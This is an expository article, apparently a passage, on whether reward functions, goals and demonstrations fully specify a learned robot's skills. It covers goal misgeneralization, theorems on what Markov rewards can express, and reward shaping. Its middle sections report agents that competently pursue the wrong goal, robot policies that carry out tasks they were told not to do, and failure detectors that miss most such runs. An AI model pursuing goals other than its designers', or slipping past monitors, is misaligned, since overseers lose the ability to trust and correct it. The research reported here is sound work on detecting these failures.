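# Whether goals and rewards can fully specify the skills of a learned robot

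## What it would mean to specify a skill completely

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's controller instead of programming its movements by hand. They state what they want as a numerical reward, a goal or an instruction in words, or they supply recorded examples. A training algorithm then adjusts a neural network until the robot's behaviour fits. The resulting controllers do many things that the statement does not contain, which raises the question of in what sense the statement specifies them. The question is partly practical, because engineers want to produce particular skills, and partly about safety, because they need to find out which skills the robot has learned.

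In an invented example, simpler than most real cases, a robot arm on a kitchen counter receives the instruction "put the mug on the shelf". During training, it received a reward of 1 when the mug stood on the shelf, which ended the attempt, and 0 at every other moment. The trained arm swings wide of the kettle on its way to the mug. It takes the mug by the handle, with its wrist turned so that it still has room to move at the shelf. It grips hard enough to lift the mug without cracking it, and if the mug starts to slide, it tightens its grip or sets the mug down and takes hold again. Neither the instruction nor the reward specifies the force, the path or how to respond to a slipping mug.

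### Rewards, goals, instructions and demonstrations

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the world is in some *state* at each time step (where the arm, the mug and the kettle are, and how they are moving) and the robot takes an *action*, here a small motion of the arm or gripper. The *policy* is the learned mapping from what the robot observes, and any instruction it receives, to its actions. Observations can omit part of the state. For example, a camera above the counter does not show the far side of the mug. A policy that keeps a record of past observations can then do better than one that uses only the latest image.

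The *reward function* is a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number. The *return* is the sum of these numbers from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Training seeks a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over randomness in the world and in the policy's own choices. In an example of Murphy's, with γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. An arm that finishes sooner therefore scores slightly higher, even though nobody specified speed as a goal. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, so an engineer may adopt it for reasons unrelated to the skill being taught.

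In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of the word "goal" in this literature. In one, the goal is always to maximise return. In the other, a goal is a particular accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. The second use is the ordinary one, and it fits the mug example. A goal in this sense is a condition of the world that the robot is to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it as a reward.

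For simple tasks the two uses coincide. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats a goal as a set of states and rewards the robot only for reaching that set. Without discounting, the expected return then equals the probability of success within the time allowed, so maximising return means getting the mug onto the shelf as reliably as possible. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) adds that the states in such a set count as equivalent, because some variables do not matter. For example, the mug satisfies the instruction whether its handle points left or right. A goal defined this way leaves things out by design. The mug goal specifies only the final state of the world, so it omits nearly everything in the list of what the arm does to reach that state.

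An *instruction* is language that the robot receives along with its camera images. It may describe an action or only a result. For example, an instruction in *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) asks for yellow objects in the left bin and blue ones in the right, without specifying order or handling. A *demonstration* is a recorded performance of a task, by a person or a robot, from which a policy learns. A *vision-language-action policy*, or VLA policy, uses both instructions and demonstrations. It takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot actions. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard way of training one, in which the network learns, without any reward, to reproduce the action that the demonstrator took for each recorded input.

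A recording of someone shelving a mug holds information that the instruction lacks, since it includes the approach path and the closing of the gripper as numbers. But nothing in the data marks one bend of the arm as being for the handle and another for the kettle. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* that training on such recordings corrects only the final action, in which the contributions of the object, the skill and the surroundings are already mixed.

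### A competence can survive a change of goal

A *competence* is what a policy can reliably do across a stated range of conditions, regardless of what anyone asked it to do. A *skill* is a competence at one kind of task, such as grasping or walking. The mug arm's goal is to have a mug on the shelf. One of its competences is carrying a full cup level, which would be just as useful for taking the mug off the shelf.

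The best-known evidence that a learned agent can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, moving as skillfully as before. Going right had always led to the coin in the *training distribution*, the range of environments, starting states and tasks met during training, so the reward had not distinguished between the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

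Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show a single agent failing in both ways. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles well, but it followed the bot and kept losing points, whereas standing still would have scored about zero.

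Under a definition that Shah and colleagues call provisional, a model is capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The tuning can be a changed prompt or a small amount of extra training. They define a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the behaviour, without any tuning, can be viewed as doing the corresponding task well. Neither definition requires the model to have a desire or an inner picture of the goal. Their definition of capability is broader than the definition of competence given above. If a handful of demonstrations would get the mug arm to shelve bowls, shelving bowls is already one of its capabilities under this definition.

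In robots, the work of Zhang and colleagues makes the separation measurable. They write the probability of completing one stage of a task as a product:

Pr(success) = Pr(binding) × Pr(success | binding)

Binding means that the hand gets into the approach region of the correct object or destination. The second factor, which the researchers call competence, is the chance of finishing the task from there. They tested policies on familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations, along with some unfamiliar objects. One VLA policy, π0.5, succeeded in 94.0% of the original simulated tasks and 39.0% of the altered ones. Without changing the networks, the researchers then added a program that moves the hand near the correct object, to a position similar to those in the demonstrations, before giving control back. Success rose by as much as 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real arm. Much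 of the failure had come from acting in the wrong place, and the policies could still handle the object once the hand was near it. The gain somewhat overstates the policies' own competence, because the program also restricts their movements after the handover and sometimes releases the object itself.

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) describe a more direct intervention. They used OpenVLA, an openly available VLA policy, in a simulated scene with ten tasks. By adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activations at the words of the instruction, they made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. They did not change the weights, which hold whatever the network has learned. This is one model in one scene, and with only 18 runs the success rate is uncertain (44% to 84%). *Understanding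 and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports an earlier example, in which editing activations redirected a maze-solving network to other squares, though less effectively than moving its usual target, a piece of cheese, to the chosen square.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate outside such experiments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in real settings a wrong goal may itself lead to a failure of capability. If the mug arm reaches for the kettle and knocks it over, an observer cannot tell from that accident alone whether the arm had the wrong target or a poor grasp. The goal ascribed to a policy is also a hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests to favour "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of their agent's behaviour.

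### Four readings of "fully specify"

Someone who claims that a reward fully specifies the mug arm's skill could mean any of four things:

- Expression: some reward function makes the wanted behaviour the best one.
- Determination: that reward singles the behaviour out, so that no other behaviour scores as well.
- Production: training on the reward yields the competence.
- Articulation: someone can state what the policy has learned, or call it up in words.

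The goal of putting a mug on the shelf seems easy to express as a reward. The reward ranks successful behaviour above unsuccessful behaviour, and an engineer who cares about the handle can subtract points for excessive force. Requirements about the past are harder to express. If the arm should wipe the shelf first, and a wiped shelf looks the same as an unwiped one, a reward that depends only on the current image will be the same whether or not the arm wiped it. Murphy says that most of the literature assumes a reward computed from the current state and action or the latest change of state, but that in general the reward will have to depend on a longer history. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. This is disputed, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that some meaningful goals do not.

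Determination fails easily, because different policies can satisfy the same specification equally well. This is called *underdetermination*. A grasp by the handle and a grasp by the rim both earn 1 if they take the same time, and Murphy notes that a single decision problem can have several optimal policies. Underdetermination also arises when two policies would earn different rewards in some situations, but those situations never occur in training. If the shelf always hung to the left of the sink in training, "put the mug on the shelf" and "put the mug to the left of the sink" earned the same reward. Shah and colleagues describe this as two settings of the network's parameters that do equally well on the training data but differ at test, where the network's built-in biases and chance determine which setting training arrives at. An extra term in the reward would settle the choice between handle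 and rim, but it would not help with the sink, because the reward was already correct and the training kitchens were too similar.

A reward can pass both of these tests and still fail to produce the skill. An untrained arm moving at random may never get a mug onto a shelf, so every attempt scores 0 and the robot has no basis for preferring one attempt over another. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward, and it arises even when the reward function is correct. Conversely, a robot can learn a skill from demonstrations when nobody has written a reward.

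Articulating a skill means putting the rule it follows into words. An engineer who watches the arm can report that it recovers from slips, yet be unable to say how much it tightens its grip for a given amount of sliding. Philosophers call knowledge tacit when its possessor shows it in performance but cannot put it fully into words. Using instructions to call up a skill or hold it back is a separate matter and can fail separately. Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA *not* to do one of its ten tasks, and in 95 of 120 runs it did the forbidden task. None of the ten instructions in its final round of training contained a negation, so the result is unsurprising, but a person who relied on the word "not" would have been misled.

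For the mug arm, the answer to the first question is yes for the bare task. The answers to the other three are no, perhaps and mostly no, and knowing the first does very little to settle them.

### What a check of the objective misses

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, requires more than checking that the objective is correct. In CoinRun and the world of coloured spheres, the reward was correct, so checking it would not have revealed a problem. Langosco and colleagues conclude that optimising an objective does not guarantee that the resulting policy pursues it. They consider this more dangerous than a loss of ability, which can cause accidents, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

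Making the policy better does not reliably help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a world model, which predicts the state that follows a given state and action. Better predictions would probably make the policy less clumsy in new surroundings. They could also make it more effective at doing the wrong thing if the reward estimate it plans with is systematically biased.

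A high success rate does not show that a skill is completely specified either. Jang and colleagues gave an empty instruction to six trained VLA policies that had completed 75.5% to 96.0% of their instructed tasks in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed some task in the scene in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The usual benchmark misses this behaviour because it counts how often the robot does what it was told. The behaviour probably comes from the demonstrations, which each begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete, so the training data contain no examples of holding still.

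Detectors designed to catch a failing robot can similarly miss one that is successfully completing a forbidden task. When OpenVLA carried out tasks it had been told not to do, a detector that looks for uncertainty in the robot's choice of action flagged 21% of those runs, and one trained to predict success flagged 7%.

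## Which behaviours a reward function can express

Most discussion of what rewards can express starts from the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes his claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number. Suppose the owner of the mug arm wants the mug on the shelf, gentle handling and a wide path around the kettle. If the hypothesis is true, some reward function gives the highest expected return to the behaviour that the owner wants.

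The hypothesis is a claim about goals, and it leaves open whether anyone can find the reward or whether training on it would produce a skill. A separate thesis, "reward is enough", extends the idea from goals to abilities. The phrase "well thought of" is also loose. To prove or refute the hypothesis, researchers must first decide what counts as a goal and when a reward captures it, and whether the hypothesis holds depends heavily on those decisions.

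### A reward that copies the policy

One reading makes the hypothesis easy to prove. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suppose that the goal is simply a particular policy, π\*. The policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state, and memoryless, so it looks only at the current state. The following reward then expresses it:

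r(s, a) = +1 if a = π\*(s), and −1 otherwise

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and π\* earns 1 at every step, so π\* is optimal. A policy that departs from π\* at step t loses 2γᵗ, so any policy that behaves differently in a state it reaches earns less.

This reward adds nothing as a specification, because to write it the engineer must already know the right action in every state, which is the whole policy. For the mug arm, that means a motor command for every arrangement of arm, mug and kettle, including the right grip force and the recovery from every way the mug can slip. An engineer who had a table of these commands could load it into the robot and skip the training.

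Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the question "rather trivial". They note that training on a robotics problem typically does not find the best possible policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. The policy-matching reward ranks them badly. Suppose one arm copies π\* exactly, except that it opens its gripper once in mid-air and drops the mug. Another arm shelves the mug safely along a path a few centimetres to the side. The first arm scores higher because it has one mismatched action and the second has dozens.

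### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate what a designer wants from the reward that conveys it to the learner. They consider three forms that the designer's wish could take:

- a set of acceptable policies, any of which will do;
- an ordering of policies, from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked;
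- an ordering of trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

An ordering of policies holds more information than a choice of the best one. In a small world with a goal square and a fire, an agent that never moves and an agent that walks into the fire both miss the goal, but a designer would normally want to rank the first above the second. An ordering of trajectories can also take into account how the agent reaches the goal, such as whether it does so safely and within thirty steps.

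Abel and colleagues consider only environments with finitely many states and *Markov* rewards, the usual kind, which ignore everything before the current step. The strict version of their test requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest return and every other policy to earn less. The looser version lets acceptable policies earn different returns, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. They prove that each of the three forms of task includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

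One example is the task "always move the same direction". A robot moves over a finite grid, and the state is only its position. It may start in any cell, and if it moves into a wall it stays where it is. The designer accepts four policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) and rejects all others.

Suppose that some reward makes always-left and always-right both optimal. Let V\*(s) be the highest return obtainable from cell s. Always-left is optimal from every cell, so a step left followed by optimal behaviour achieves V\*(s):

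V\*(s) = r(s, left) + γV\*(cell to the left of s)

The same reasoning applies to always-right:

V\*(s) = r(s, right) + γV\*(cell to the right of s)

Both actions are therefore optimal in every cell. Now take a policy that goes left in some cells and right in others. At each step, one of the two equations describes what it does. Substituting them into each other for n steps gives

V\*(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV\*(sₙ)

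where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that the mixed policy collects, and sₙ is the cell it has reached. With γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the mixed policy's return is also V\*(s). The reward has made zigzagging optimal, although the designer rejects it.

No reward function passes the looser version of the test either. If always-right were acceptable but not optimal, the policy-improvement theorem implies that changing its action in some single cell would make it better. The changed policy would no longer move in only one direction, so an unacceptable policy would beat an acceptable one. The same argument applies to the other three policies, so all four must be optimal, and the mixtures then tie with them.

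The reward for a step left depends only on the cell, but the designer's judgement of that step depends on what the robot does in other cells. The same problem arises for a robot that may circle a table in either direction but must not turn back, if its state includes only its position.

A reward function cannot always rank acceptable trajectories above unacceptable ones. Suppose an arm with two grippers handles one object at each of two stations and must use a different gripper each time, in either order, but the state does not record which gripper it used first. Let a and b be the rewards for using the left and right grippers at the first station, c and d the corresponding rewards at the second, and γ the discount factor. The acceptable trajectories earn a + γd and b + γc, and the unacceptable ones earn a + γc and b + γd. Both pairs add up to a + b + γ(c + d), so the acceptable trajectories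 cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare among random ones. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the environments, some sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that had a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Engineers do not choose tasks at random, so these results give little idea of how often the problem arises in practice.

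Abel and colleagues also provide a method for finding a suitable reward when one exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. But the designer has to supply the acceptable policies, so the objection to the policy-matching reward applies here too. The method also requires knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for a robot meant to work in many different kitchens.

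### What memory repairs and what it costs

A reward function can express the direction task once the state also records the direction of the robot's first move. The robot then receives 0 for a step in that direction and −1 for any other step. All four acceptable policies earn 0, and every zigzag that the robot actually performs earns less. Similarly, adding a single yes-or-no entry for whether the shelf has been wiped is enough for the arm that must wipe the shelf before it places the mug.

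Each fact added to the state makes the learning problem larger. Recording the first direction multiplies the number of states by five, because the record has four possible directions and a blank. Ten independent yes-or-no facts multiply it by 1,024. The engineer must also know in advance which facts about the past will matter. The general solution is to let the reward depend on the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that reward machines, which are small automata that track progress through a task, hold just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again.

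Memory does not help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same behaviour, so every reward gives them the same return. This is a serious limitation for skills. If the mug never slips in the arm's environment, no reward can give a higher return to an arm that would catch it than to one that would let it fall. Bowling and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of rewards, because in their account a goal concerns what happens, and the same things happen under both policies. That view is reasonable for goals, but a competence also includes what the policy would do in conditions that may never arise, so a reward can express it only if the environment contains those conditions.

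### Five conditions on what a person wants

Bowling and colleagues try to settle the hypothesis by stating exactly what it requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if the person prefers the histories it tends to produce at every length beyond some point. They also allow the discount factor to vary from step to step. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward captures the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

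*Completeness* means that, for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone may be unable to say whether a scratched family table is worse than an hour's delay to dinner, yet not consider them equally bad. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes the same point about a walk on the beach and breakfast, which may have no common measure.

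*Transitivity* means that if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C. A shopper violates this if they choose a quiet vacuum cleaner over a fast one, a fast one over a thorough one, and a thorough one over a quiet one, perhaps because they focus on a different feature each time.

*Independence* means that if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that gives A or C to a gamble that gives B or C with the same odds. A parent with one sweet and two children violates this if they don't mind which child gets the sweet but would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. Under independence, a coin toss between two equally good results is as good as either result. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the Allais paradox, in which many people choose a sure prize over a larger uncertain one, then switch when both prizes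 become less likely by the same factor.

*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is tea now, B is tea in ten minutes and C is a scalded child. A person who would not accept any chance of C, however small, to have the tea sooner violates continuity. Such a person has *lexicographic* preferences, in which one concern takes absolute priority and the others only break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory of decision problems with such priorities and traces the sufficiency of a single number to continuity.

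With these four conditions, a person's preferences already have a numerical utility u, and some reward exists. It is the change in utility that each step brings, given everything that came before. But computing it can require complete memory of the history, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A stand for a step t followed by the future A. For every step, there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that

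u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

for all futures A and B. Putting the same step in front of two futures can therefore weaken the preference between them, but cannot reverse it. The utility of a history then splits into the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the return as defined earlier except that the discount can vary.

Someone who usually prefers soup to salad but wants salad for dinner after having soup for lunch violates the fifth condition, because the lunch reverses the preference. The direction task violates it for the same reason, since the designer wants the next step to go in the same direction as the first. Recording the lunch or the first step in the state removes the violation.

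Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used similar conditions to separate goals that concern only the result, as in chess, from goals that also concern how it is achieved, as in gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. When only the result matters, the utility of a trajectory is a score for its last state minus a score for its first. Putting the mug on the shelf is a goal of this kind, while carrying a full cup level is more like gymnastics. A Markov reward can express both, but for level carrying somebody has to specify the penalty for each tilt of the cup.

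Decades of psychological experiments have shown that people often violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that the way people pursue their goals is distinct from the goals themselves, and that their theorem assumes people can express their goals rationally. This protects the theorem but makes the hypothesis narrower than Sutton's, which covers "all" goals. Someone who gives absolute priority to a child's safety, for example, appears to have a goal in the ordinary sense and is not obviously irrational. Abel, who also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, joins Ho and Harutyunyan in advising researchers to know what they give up when they write a reward and to be open to other ways of describing goals.

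Later work mostly accepts the theorem and questions its framing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) does not dispute the theorem itself, but argues that the hypothesis runs into different difficulties for a goal that operates over generations than for the many goals that serve it within an organism's lifetime, such as regulating temperature. This matters less for a robot, whose designer can state preferences directly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward functions as one notation for goals. It classes two assumptions as choices about meaning and suggests exploring alternatives to them. The first is that goals are preferences over histories, and the second is that these preferences determine which policy is better.

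### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that engineers might want. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does. Under this strict test, they find that Markov rewards can express almost no tasks of any of the three kinds.

When a task has several objectives, a single reward can replace the separate ones only if the task amounts to a fixed weighting of them, such as three parts speed to one part gentleness. This rules out giving one objective absolute priority over the others. It also rules out judging a policy by its lowest average score on any objective, or maximising speed subject to a limit on average spillage, except when only one objective matters or no policy affects whether the limit holds.

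Bowling and colleagues show how such a limit conflicts with the independence condition. In an invented version of their argument, an owner allows an average of half a cup of spillage per day. Robot A spills half a cup a day and has a speed score of 6. Robot B scores 10 but spills a full cup, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose that robot C, which spills nothing and scores 2, replaces A or B on a randomly chosen half of the days. A and C together average a quarter of a cup and a score of 4. B and C average half a cup, which the owner allows, and a score of 6. The owner now prefers B with C to A with C, although C's contribution is the same in both.

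Skalse and Abate consider a risk-averse owner who prefers a certain return of 5 to a gamble that yields 11 half of the time and nothing otherwise. An ordinary learner would choose the gamble because its average return, 5.5, is higher. Economists describe risk aversion by applying a curved function to the payoff, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot reproduce this curve when γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so one cannot be a curved function of the other. In a particular environment, many of those trajectories cannot occur, and a curved version may then exist. But an engineer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct it, and it would not carry over to a different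 one.

Memory can solve part of this problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number gives a total of 1 every time. An owner who subtracts more than 2 points from the average total for each unit of variance prefers the second behaviour, which requires the agent to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues note that adding this number to the state overcomes the difficulty.

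Skalse and Abate call their third kind of task *modal*, because it concerns what could happen as well as what does. Their example is the instruction to always remain *able* to return to the starting state. For the mug arm, a similar instruction would be never to leave a mug where the arm could not reach it again. An ordinary reward can express this in any one known kitchen, with a penalty for leaving a mug in each place that is out of reach. But no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment, because the places that are out of reach differ between kitchens. Listing them for each kitchen would defeat much of the purpose of having the robot learn. Modal instructions would still be useful for robots that engineers train in simulation. If accidents are more likely in reality than in the simulation, a robot that avoids states from which an accident *could* quickly follow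 has a larger margin of safety than one trained only to avoid accidents.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, presented the failures on these three kinds of task as a disproof. Bowling and colleagues would describe many of the same failures as violations of their conditions, and the two sides largely agree about the mathematics. They differ on whether a spillage limit or a strict priority is a goal the hypothesis ought to cover. For an engineer who wants a robot to respect a spillage limit, the hypothesis in Sutton's unrestricted form is wrong. The behaviour can still be trained, however. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms that handle strict priorities, limits, risk and some modal tasks without reducing them to one Markov reward.

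### One number or several

Proponents of "reward is enough", including Sutton, argue that a single number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and caution about risk. They regard methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector of length one. They argue for keeping the objectives separate, as a vector of rewards.

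Their mathematical objection is that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for gentleness, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for gentleness, and a third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and the better of the extremes scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced one. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 5 on both objectives, but each time the arm would be either too slow to be useful or rough with the mug.

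A single reward need not be a weighted sum. If the state keeps running totals for speed and gentleness, the arm can receive the smaller of the two at the end of each attempt, so that the balanced policy scores highest. A reward can also express caution about risk if each step earns the change in a curved function of the running total. These scalar rewards depend on the past, so they do not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems about Markov rewards. However much memory the state has, no such reward can express absolute priorities or a limit on an average over many attempts, because both violate the continuity condition.

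Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. A robot that has learned separate estimates for speed and gentleness can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, while a robot that has only seen a blend of the two cannot separate them. Separate estimates also make a bad decision easier to explain, because they show which objective the robot gave up for another. They accept that a learner with a single reward might develop internal signals for several objectives, as they think evolution has done in animals, but consider it more practical to build the objectives in from the start.

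To determine a robot's behaviour from a list of rewards, someone still has to decide how to trade them off, such as how much spilled tea to accept for a faster delivery. Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get these trade-offs wrong at first. They propose that a system learn good policies for many trade-offs, run the one that best fits the current priorities, and let an overseer review the results and revise the priorities or the list of objectives.

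## Why one reward leaves many policies equally good

A reward can express a goal perfectly and still leave most of the robot's movement unspecified, because many different movements reach the goal. Geometry alone can cause this, as a simple arm shows.

The arm has three links of length 1 and lies flat on a table, with its base at (0, 0). It earns a reward of 1 for touching the point (2, 0) with its tip. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the angles of the three links, each measured from the horizontal axis. The tip touches the point whenever

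cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + cos θ₃ = 2 and sin θ₁ + sin θ₂ + sin θ₃ = 0

Three of the postures that satisfy these equations are:

| Link angles | End of first link | End of second link | Tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, 0°, −60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0.87) | (2, 0) |
| 0°, 60°, −60° | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (2, 0) |
| −60°, 0°, 60° | (0.5, −0.87) | (1.5, −0.87) | (2, 0) |

All three postures earn the same reward because the reward depends only on the arm's tip. But if a vase stands at (0.5, 0.87), the first posture puts a joint where the vase is, and the other two miss it. A tie between postures is harmless, and even desirable, if the owner doesn't mind which one the arm uses, but here the owner does.

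With two equations and three unknown angles, there are infinitely many solutions. The last link can point anywhere between about −75.5° and 75.5°, and for each direction inside that range the first two links can bend either way. The solutions form a closed loop, so the arm could move through all of them while keeping its tip on the point. A policy also has to choose among many paths to the final posture.

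Many real robot arms have seven joints, and *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test VLA policies. Six numbers fix the pose of the hand, three for position and three for orientation, so a seven-joint arm usually has one degree of freedom left over. People can feel the same freedom by resting a palm on a table and swinging the elbow. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how the nervous system settles on one movement when the body can do the same thing in many ways, which movement scientists call the degrees-of-freedom problem. The mug arm has even more choice, because "mug on the shelf" does not fix the hand's pose.

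### What breaks the tie

Engineers often subtract a penalty for effort or jerky movement, which removes some of the tied policies. Suppose the three-link arm starts out straight and the penalty is the sum of the squares of its joint rotations. The first posture turns the joints by 60°, −60° and −60°, for a penalty of 10,800. The second turns them by 0°, 60° and −120°, for a penalty of 18,000, so it is no longer tied with the first. The third is the mirror image of the first and has the same penalty, which leaves a tie between an arm that hits the vase and an arm that misses it. Some other postures have slightly lower penalties, such as the one with its links pointing at roughly 47°, 12° and −70°, but each of them has a mirror image too. If the arm instead starts slightly bent towards the vase, the penalty is lower on the side where the arm hits it.

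When several policies earn the same reward, the training process determines which one the robot learns. The network's weights usually start out random, and they make some movements more likely than others. The learner then tries random variations and makes the successful ones more likely. If the arm's elbow happens to be on the side away from the vase when the arm first touches the point, the arm will practise that movement more and may never explore the other side.

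A master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, van Buuren's *Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation* (2025), gives some idea of how much both the reward and chance can matter. A simulated seven-joint arm learned to pour liquid from a glass into a container on a scale. Its reward was

R = exp(−T/wₜ) · wₛ · S − wₑ · E

where T is the time taken, S scores the weight of liquid on the scale, E is effort, and the three w's are weights. Van Buuren kept wₛ constant and tried five values of each of the other two, which made 25 settings, and trained three policies for each setting. In 16 settings the arm learned to complete the task, in five it learned nothing useful, and in four it learned something else.

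Even the successful arms poured differently. A fast policy started pouring after about two seconds and reached the target weight at about 5.5 seconds. A slow one tipped the glass sideways and poured the later part of the liquid in small gulps. Other policies shook the glass as they poured, traced the rim of the container, or spread the liquid around as if watering plants. The reward has no term for shaking the glass or tracing the rim.

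Most of these differences came from changing the reward, so they show how sensitive behaviour is to the reward weights, not whether policies tie under the same reward. The repeated runs are more relevant to ties. Six settings received two labels because runs with an identical reward ended in different behaviours, which van Buuren attributes to chance differences in the policy's starting weights or the learning updates. These policies may not be exactly tied, because training may have stopped at policies that earn different returns but that no small change would improve. Van Buuren also classified the behaviours by eye, and the simulated liquid only approximates a real one.

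### Shaping a reward without changing its best policies

Engineers can also add rewards for progress, to help a robot that would rarely succeed by chance. A poorly designed bonus changes which behaviour is best. If the three-link arm earned 0.1 every time its tip moved closer to the point and lost nothing for moving away, it could earn more by moving back and forth than by touching the point, which ends the attempt.

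In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, restate it as follows. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that is 0 wherever an attempt ends, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

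where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

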